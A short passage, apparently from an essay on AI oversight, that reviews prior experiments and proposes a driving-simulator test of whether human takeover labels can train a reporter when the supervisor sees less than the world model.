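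No one appears to have published a test like this on takeover labels, though companies may have run one privately. Several experiments contain parts of one. Saunders and colleagues counted real catastrophes, but their overseer could see the whole screen. The test-track studies staged dangers that attentive drivers failed to avoid, but had no reporter trained on takeovers to score. Li, Yan and colleagues let their simulated robot fail without help, so they knew the outcome, but they used the takeovers to train policies. The cheapest full version would probably use a driving simulator that shows the supervisor only the view from the driver's seat and also gives the world model the roof sensor's data.
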